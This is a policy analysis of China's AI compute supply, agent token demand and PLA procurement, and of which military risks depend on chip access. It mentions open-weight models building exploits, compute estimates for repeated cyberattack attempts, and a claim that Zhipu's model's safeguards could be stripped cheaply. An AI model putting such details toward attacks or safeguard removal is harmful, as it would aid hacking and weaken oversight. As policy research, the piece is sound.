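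A weaker model falls further behind a stronger one on long tasks because its mistakes add up. A model that gets 99% of steps right will complete 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time, while one that gets 95% right will do so only 8% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but that takes more steps and more compute. If a program can check the result, a company can also make up for a weaker model by running it several times and keeping the attempt that works, which again uses more compute.

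### Agents on a single machine

Small models avoid data centres altogether. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the parameters:

| Model | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits per parameter | Machine that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (Alibaba, 2025) | 30.5 billion | 15 GB | Laptop with 32 GB |
| Xing 4 (China Telecom) | 285 billion | 143 GB | Workstation with 192 GB |
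| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | Server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Server with eight B300s |

The Qwen model uses only 3.3 billion parameters for each token, or about 1.7 GB. A laptop that reads 200 GB a second from memory could therefore generate at most about 120 tokens a second. The limit would be about 12 for a 32-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for each token. Reading long documents takes more arithmetic, so the laptop would be much slower at it than a data centre. A model this small will also fail at many tasks that V4-Pro can do.

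Tencent has gone furthest in serving many people with a small model. Its WeChat assistant, Xiaowei, had 30 million daily users in November and runs on a specialised model that handles text and images. Tencent expects that offering it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost less per quarter than its chatbot Yuanbao did earlier in the year, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). The forecast comes from managers defending heavy spending, but it is plausible if most users make simple requests.

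### China's demand in 2026

China used 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to National Data Administration counts reported in Zhu's *China’s Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months*. By June, daily use had passed 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The two counts may use different methods, since use would have had to more than triple in three months after growing 40% in the previous three. But demand clearly rose fast. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao model alone handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June.

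Agents and coding tools account for much of the growth in token use. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, told The Business Times that an average exchange used about 10,000 tokens when reasoning models became common and more than 50,000 in 2026. By late October, Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy was using more tokens than its chatbot Yuanbao, according to Caixin. ByteDance's rival office product reached 8 million daily users within three months of launch, according to Yicai's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据 AI办公进入实战期* (2026).

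Estimates of chip demand based on token counts are too high, because the counts can include cached text. If all 500 trillion tokens were new and went through a model with 40 billion active parameters, serving them would take about 2.3 million H100s at 20% utilisation. That is more than 80% of the compute ChinaTalk estimated was available to Chinese companies, so most of the tokens must come from caches or go through much smaller models.

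### Rationing

Even so, several developers ran short:

- Z.ai limited the number of coding subscriptions it sold because demand had risen so quickly. It reopened sales on July 31 after adding capacity, according to Lü (2026), in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*. It has since added more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips, as the headline of TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) puts it.
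- Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions on July 19, days after it released Kimi K3. It said that 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to its limits and that its GPUs "are feeling it". Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models, Shen reports.
- DeepSeek began limiting free users of its app and website in November, citing "insufficient computing power", according to Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). Some reached their daily limit in under two hours.

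DeepSeek's limits applied to people who chat for free. Customers who pay to use its models in their own software had separate rules, and their use had risen sharply. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, V4.1-Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in the week ending November 15, up from 15.8 trillion in a week in mid-September, according to 第一财经's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026). DeepSeek seems to have limited free users to protect service for its paying customers, many of whom run agents.

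Moonshot's pause could have happened without export controls, because a popular new product can overwhelm a company anywhere and American developers are short of compute too. DeepSeek's shortage is harder to explain without them, because it had lasted for months and the company had warned about it in April.

### Prices went both ways

The price of Z.ai's mid-tier coding subscription rose from 149 to 538 yuan a month, Ma reports. In April, the company stopped automatically renewing its old plans, which had no weekly limit. The new plans charge separately for input, output and cached tokens, and count weekends as off-peak, according to iFeng's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026). Fixed-price subscriptions with loose limits work badly for agents, because one heavy user can run agents all day.

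Meanwhile, the price per token often fell. DeepSeek cut V4-Pro's prices by 75% in May, to 0.025 yuan per million cached input tokens (Global Times, *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). Some Chinese developers cut prices by as much as 99% over six months, and some charged more at busy times (Zhou, *The Price of Intelligence*, 2026). Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek offered discounts of up to 50% during the Double 11 shopping festival in November (Wang and Ma, *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time*, 2026).

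Falling prices suggest that scarcity was uneven, but they don't show that chips are plentiful, because better methods reduce the cost of each token and companies will sell at a loss to win customers. At a conference in Shanghai in November, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a local network company, said that surplus and shortage existed "at the same time" because the available chips were often the wrong model, in the wrong region or free at the wrong hour (Yicai, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026).

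### Training a model to be a good agent

Reinforcement learning for agents takes a lot of compute because each attempt at a practice task can be long. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 100,000 tasks. Generating each token and training on it takes about 8 operations per parameter. If an attempt contains 80,000 new tokens, the total is about 4 × 10²² operations, or 115,000 H100-hours at 10% utilisation. If the attempts are 25 times longer, the total rises to 2.9 million hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for all of V3's training.

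Training an agent wastes the most compute on the hardest tasks. Many developers score each attempt by comparing it with others at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all fail. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail about 85% of the time. Chips also sit idle while a tool runs or while the slowest attempts finish. The developer will want to repeat the training with different tasks and settings to find out what works.

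A company that downloads an open-weight agent model does not need the compute to train it, but China's leading developers need training compute to keep improving their models. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent expected the November rule on rented chips to delay its next model, but that its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said inference could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

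### From one agent to a workforce

A chip shortage hardly matters to an individual. In Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026), a Beijing resident said that about 60 yuan (roughly $9) a month buys an agent and 50 million tokens from China Mobile, which is plenty for searching the news and writing reports. Those tokens would cover 25 of the 2-million-token tasks.

WorkBuddy's average user would finish the same allowance in five days. Its 10 million daily users get through more than 100 trillion tokens a day, equal to 50 million of these tasks. The number of H100s this takes depends mostly on caching:

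| Tasks a day | All tokens new, 20% utilisation | All tokens new, 5% | 96% cached, 20% | 96% cached, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9,400 | 37,000 | 370 | 1,500 |
| 50 million (WorkBuddy's token volume) | 470,000 | 1.9 million | 19,000 | 75,000 |
| 500 million | 4.7 million | 19 million | 190,000 | 750,000 |

WorkBuddy probably belongs in the cached columns. Tencent put WorkBuddy's revenue at more than $500 million a year, based on a single week, which works out at about 1.4 cents of revenue per million tokens. Processing a million new tokens on rented H100s would cost at least 22 cents, while the cached columns imply 1 to 4 cents. Tencent may also use a smaller model than the one in this example, which would lower the cost.

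Tencent is still spending heavily, with capital expenditure of 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter and large advance payments for compute, partly to run WorkBuddy, according to DoNews' *WorkBuddy日活破千万，代价是腾讯变重了？*. If 100 million people used agents as heavily as WorkBuddy's users do (the bottom row), serving them could take 750,000 H100s even with good caching, over a quarter of the compute available to Chinese companies in spring 2026.

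Agents that work without waiting for people would use more compute. A million of them, each writing 100 tokens a second around the clock with the same 40-billion-parameter model, would need about 160,000 H100s at 5% utilisation. If six leading Chinese developers had split half of China's compute equally, that would be more than two thirds of each developer's share. To run that many agents, a developer would have to give up most of its research or most of its customers.

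## Which national-security risks depend on chip supply

A chip shortage does most to limit large hacking campaigns and automated research, because both work better with a frontier model and many copies of it. It does little to limit drones, targeting aids or specialised biological tools, which can use much smaller models. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also seem to need so few AI chips that they could get enough even when Chinese companies can't. But the PLA gets its language models from those companies, so a shortage can still affect it indirectly.

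| Risk | Does it need a frontier model? | Does it need many copies at once? | What else limits it? | Effect of a chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and targeting aids | No | No, each one carries a small chip | Sensors, labelled data, jamming, testing | Small |
| Decision support | It helps | Seldom | Military data, trust, isolated networks | Small to moderate |
| Cyber operations | For the hardest targets | For large campaigns | Secrecy, how fast defenders fix flaws | Moderate to large |
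| Biological design | Not for specialised tools | No | Laboratory skill, materials, testing | Small |
| Influence operations | No | A few for text, more for video | Accounts, knowledge of the audience | Small |
| Automated research | Yes | Yes | Experiments and physical tests | Large |

These ratings are judgements, and the ones for cyber operations and automated research could change quickly as models improve.

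### What the PLA buys

Most public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from notices the PLA posts when it wants to buy something or has awarded a contract. In the CSET report *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to identify notices related to AI, and defined AI broadly enough to include robots and virtual reality.

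State-owned arms companies and research institutes with ties to the military took 11 of the top 15 places. But nearly three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Few of these companies are under American sanctions. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, an older study, found that American export-control and sanctions lists named only 8% of 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA. An exporter who relies on those lists could easily sell to a military supplier without knowing it.

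The sums are small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. The number of notices from May to December rose 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA wanted prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The requests included sonar software to recognise submarines, algorithms to work out satellites' orbits, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

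Neither dataset includes classified purchases, and a request shows only what a unit hoped to buy. The two studies are therefore good evidence of the PLA's interests but weak evidence of its capabilities.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia in military tenders

The PLA started asking for DeepSeek's models within months of R1's release in January 2025. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a March 2025 notice for a cyber range, a network on which staff practise attack and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack". Other units wanted DeepSeek for translation, propaganda and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles.

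The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement notices naming DeepSeek over six months of 2025. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so DeepSeek is still a tiny part of military purchasing.

The PLA is also interested in other Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement records from a congressional investigation. One project required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to work on an internal military network with no internet connection. The investigators found no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

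McFaul and Bresnick also found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek-70B is probably a Meta Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Together, the two models have 102 billion parameters, which take up about 204 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, so the laboratory could run several copies of both models on two ordinary servers.

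Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. The requests show that parts of the PLA want these chips, but not that they need them. Many tenders require Chinese technology. The Jamestown Foundation reports that 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the biggest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, builds mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips. A Reuters review of tenders and patents, carried by BusinessWorld, also found PLA affiliates using Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents can't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

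### Why the military can get chips when companies can't

If the PLA had spent the whole $535.5 million on Huawei's Ascend 950DT at $20,000 each, it would have bought about 27,000 chips, or 13,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 0.5% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use in spring 2026. The PLA must have spent much less on chips through these contracts, since the contracts also covered software, vehicles and research. Classified purchases could be far larger, but even ten times as many chips would be only about 5% of ChinaTalk's estimate.

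The PLA is a small enough buyer to get through a severe national shortage. If it needs 1% of China's compute and the supply halves, it needs 2% of what remains. The government can give it priority, and it can outbid companies that have to recoup their spending. Alibaba's planned investment in AI is about 66 times the yearly value of these contracts. Smugglers can also hide 16 chips much more easily than 16,000.

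The PLA doesn't have to train its own frontier model, because it can download one. But an isolated military network can't use chips in a foreign data centre or idle chips in a commercial cloud, so the PLA needs some chips of its own. Many of them will sit idle between requests.

### Drones and targeting aids

Most targeting aids rely on computer vision, which needs little compute. A drone running the 300-million-parameter version of DINOv3 on 25 small images a second would need about a hundredth of an H100's compute. Eighty such drones, each with its own small chip, would together need less compute than one H100 provides. The PLA wouldn't have to train the model, because Meta has published it.

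Chinese military researchers use distillation to fit models onto small machines. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) covers a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image model so that a drone could analyse live video and help choose targets after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated operation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These papers describe research rather than weapons in service, but they suggest that a lack of data-centre chips isn't slowing this work.

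Large language models don't fit on drones nearly as well. Experts at a PLA artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and its V3 more suitable, according to the Jamestown Foundation. This can't be right as stated, because R1 is built on V3 and both have 671 billion parameters. Either would take up about 335 GB at 4 bits per parameter. The experts may have had one of the distilled models in mind. The version with 7 billion parameters would take up only 3.5 GB, although it reasons much less well.

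Drones also need good sensors and labelled pictures of real targets. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to detect camouflaged objects and for ways to help missiles distinguish a target from its background. The PLA needs recordings of American submarines to recognise them by sound, but these are hard to get because the submarines are quiet.

### Decision support

Decision-support systems gather reports, summarise them and suggest what a commander might do. The PLA has asked for systems that predict political unrest from news and social media, and for others that combine intelligence about a target's location. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes these systems will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

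An open-weight model can do much of this work. If 100,000 staff officers each gave an AI agent two long tasks a day, the agents would need about 300 H100s with good caching and 7,400 without any. Even 7,400 H100s would be only 0.3% of the compute available to Chinese companies. A better model would make fewer mistakes, so the PLA would still gain from frontier progress.

Chinese defence writers worry more about other obstacles to military AI than about chip supply. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. More than half of those 59 came from PLA institutions or the defence industry. The writers thought that the PLA was poor at collecting and managing data, lacked high-end sensors and did not test its systems well enough. Many did not trust AI in combat, fearing that it could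 hit friendly forces, kill civilians or start a war by accident.

Bresnick's summary of these obstacles doesn't mention a shortage of computing power. But the latest articles date from December 2022, less than three months after the first American controls on AI chips, so they are weak evidence about the years since.

The complaints about data and trust have continued. PLA publications have said that the "availability and interpretability of the data are poor", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China’s PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, and the PLA has little recent combat experience. The Jamestown Foundation reports that defence institutes evaluating DeepSeek models complained about small test samples and unsteady response times. DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. With more chips the PLA could run more simulated tests, but it would still lack records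 from real battles.

Corruption may make testing less reliable too. In a March 2024 speech, He Weidong, then one of China's most senior officers, criticised poor equipment and false reports to the military leadership, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025). The authorities reportedly detained him a year later. Commanders who can't rely on test reports will struggle to tell which AI systems are ready to use.

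### Cyber operations

Better models matter more in hacking. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. In a joint report with the Select Committee on the CCP, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that the model did this about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

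The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in this area. That is reasonable, though a gap of five months is only slightly smaller than six, and it is close to the four-month gap in hacking that CAISI and UK AISI measured for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Building exploits is only part of an attack, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated attack in just one of ten attempts.

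An attacker with plenty of chips can make up for some failures by trying again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 22 attempts will succeed about 90% of the time. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be in a real attack, because a failure could alert the target.

Repeated attempts at a cyberattack still take fairly little compute. Suppose each attempt uses 100 million tokens on a model with 40 billion active parameters. An H100 at 5% utilisation would need about two hours per attempt with good caching and 45 hours with none. A hundred thousand attempts a month would need between 250 and 6,250 H100s, at most 0.2% of the compute available to Chinese companies. A chip shortage would therefore not stop China from using existing models against many targets. It matters more for training better models and for searching huge amounts of software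 for unknown flaws, a search that can use almost any number of chips. Defenders can run the same search, so an American advantage in chips helps them if they also fix the flaws they find.

It is unclear how closely the PLA works with the companies that make these models. IANS reports that people associated with a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the two, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

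Open-weight models also help attackers with no ties to the Chinese government. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that the hacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. Restricting China's chip supply does not affect models people have already downloaded.

### Biological design tools

Biological design tools predict how proteins, genes or other molecules behave, or propose new ones. The largest openly described models of this kind took roughly 10²⁴ operations to train. About 520 H100s running at 25% utilisation could train one in 90 days, and a Chinese company can still rent that many abroad without the supplier needing a licence. Many useful tools need far less compute to train, and researchers have published a lot of them, so chip controls can't stop a well-funded laboratory from getting them.

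General-purpose language models could add a different risk by guiding people who lack expert training. This risk depends on how capable the best available model is and how well its safeguards work, but hardly on the number of chips, because answering one person's questions takes very little compute. With either kind of model, the user still needs laboratory skills, the right materials and repeated physical tests.

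The Department of Defense's report describes the PLA's medical institutions as major centres of biotechnology research, including synthetic biology. It doesn't say that a shortage of AI chips is slowing that work.

### Influence operations

PLA researchers have complained that they lack staff who know foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing propaganda, according to an earlier Pentagon report cited in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). Language models solve this problem, and even fairly old ones write fluently in many languages.

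They can also do it with little compute. A model with 40 billion active parameters could write a million comments a day on about 40 H100s at 5% utilisation, if it read 2,000 tokens and wrote 200 for each comment. Video takes much more compute. The PLA has requested a deepfake system that could replace faces in videos, with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. In another request, it asked for software to detect deepfakes made by others.

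Writing the comments may be the easy part of an influence campaign. During military exercises around Taiwan in 2024, China spread its messages partly through accounts that impersonated Taiwanese citizens, DefenseScoop reports. Such a campaign needs accounts that platforms don't delete and messages that people believe, and having more chips doesn't provide either.

### When scale could matter much more

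The argument that the PLA needs few chips is based on how it used AI from 2023 to 2026. If agents become good enough to do research or run cyber operations on their own, the PLA may want as many agents as it can get. Running a million agents around the clock would take about 6% of the compute available to Chinese companies in spring 2026. The Chinese government could take these chips from companies in a crisis, but the American government could take far more from its own companies.

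Simulation could use a lot of compute too. A military can let AI commanders fight millions of simulated battles to find better tactics, and the PLA has requested a system that would use reinforcement learning to coordinate unmanned vehicles. But a tactic that works in an unrealistic simulation may fail in a war. Simulating the physics of a weapon often needs very precise arithmetic, which some AI chips do slowly, so a count of H100-equivalents is a poor guide to how well a country can do it.

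Automated AI research is the strongest reason to worry about scale, because it could turn a lead in compute into a growing lead in AI models, which would also be better at hacking and military planning. The size of this effect is uncertain because China could copy some of the methods and much military research still has to wait for physical tests.

### Three ways to misjudge the risk

A chip count alone doesn't show what capabilities the chips support. Huawei's data centre at Horinger could spend the same two months training one large model or serving office workers. The PLA laboratory's 16 H100s would be negligible in any national total, but its research might help missiles recognise their targets.

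Benchmark scores can overstate or understate how well a model would perform in real use. A targeting aid that does well on clear test pictures may fail in fog or under jamming, and a hacking test may leave out the staff who would notice a real attack. But a military could also get better results than the benchmark suggests by adding its own data and tools to a published model, or by letting it try many times.

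It is also easy to misjudge how fast a capability will spread. An open Chinese model could build exploits about five months after a restricted-access American model could, so any assessment that treats such a lead as permanent will soon be wrong. Armed forces usually take longer to adopt a capability, because they have to test the system, connect it to their equipment and train people to use it. The PLA asked for DeepSeek within two months of R1's release, but learning to depend on a model takes much longer than requesting it.

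### How official assessments treat compute

The latest Pentagon report on China's military, published in December 2025, calls advanced chips the "implied foundation" of the PLA's plans for AI but says little about quantities. It says China was behind the West in the most advanced GPUs through 2024 and was looking for workarounds. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the report finds that American restrictions have constrained China's AI industry, but that smuggling has probably supplied DeepSeek and Huawei with chips for projects with possible military uses.

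Its pages on AI and chips don't estimate how much compute the PLA has or how much any military task requires. They mostly describe 2024, when the PLA was experimenting with AI and working out how to use it in combat, so they don't cover the surge of interest in DeepSeek. They give a general reason to restrict chips but do little to show which restrictions would reduce which risks.

CAISI tests how capable Chinese models are, and BIS's rule on rented chips makes some distinction between uses of compute by exempting recommender systems. To judge military risk, an assessor would also need to know how many copies of a model the PLA could run and for what purposes.

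### What training thresholds miss

Some governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while dangerous abilities may appear only in later tests.

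Models of similar ability can fall on different sides of a compute threshold, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash probably do. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, a training run of 10²⁵ operations two years from now will produce a model as good as one that takes 3.6 × 10²⁶ today. Most vision models for drones would fall far below both the European threshold and Biden's general one.

People can also change a model cheaply after its developer releases it. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that people could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. At $2 per H100-hour, $4,000 pays for 2,000 hours, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations at 25% utilisation, which is about 5,600 times less than the European threshold.

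Distillation is another gap in chip controls. AsiaOne reports that researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely within military networks. This was probably a small training job, and its value came from a model that OpenAI had already trained.

Training thresholds also don't account for how many copies of a model run at once, which matters most for a large hacking campaign. They work better for identifying models that need testing than for measuring how dangerous a model is.

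### The case for controls

The best argument for chip controls is that they can weaken the PLA's AI even if some chips still reach it. McFaul and Bresnick point out that companies, not the government, make China's best models, and that the PLA is adopting them. If a chip shortage slows DeepSeek and Zhipu, the PLA has to use weaker models, even if it has all the chips it needs to run them. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's AI ambitions. Controls on large clusters and chipmaking machines can cause such a shortage even if smugglers bring in a few servers.

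A delay of several months is most valuable in cyber operations. If American companies have the best model for finding software flaws five months before anyone can download an equivalent, they can fix many of those flaws before attackers find them. The delay matters less for a targeting system that takes two years to test, because using a slightly older model would make little difference. If AI starts to automate research, even a short lead could become a large advantage, and China would have too few chips to catch up by running more AI agents.

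### The case that controls miss the main risks

The opposing argument is that most of these risks require little compute. A drone can use a small Chinese-made chip and an open vision model, and the PLA can keep using every language model it has already downloaded. More chips would not give the PLA better sonar recordings or make its officers trust the software. McFaul supports controls but has also said that the variety of technologies the PLA wants shows America's "limited ability to really hammer or constrain" Chinese military modernisation, according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Chan told Congress that export controls are "only partial solutions" and that most American effort should go into improving the country's own AI.

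If that is right, the United States needs defences designed for each risk:

- Against better sensors and targeting, Probasco and colleagues recommend deception, ways to hide from sensors, and forces that can keep working after an attack.
- For decision support, they suggest talks with China about responsible use, to make an accidental war less likely. They doubt that either country would accept binding limits.
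- Against hacking, the government can test new open-weight models quickly and help companies fix flaws. The House committees also want suppliers to disclose which model is inside a product, and want Chinese models kept out of federal contract work, IANS reports.
- For biological risks, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are asking for.
- Against influence operations, platforms can look for networks of fake accounts.

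If China had ten times as many chips, decoys and DNA checks would still work about as well, but defences against hacking would be less effective. Attackers would run more copies of better models, so defenders would have to find and fix flaws faster.
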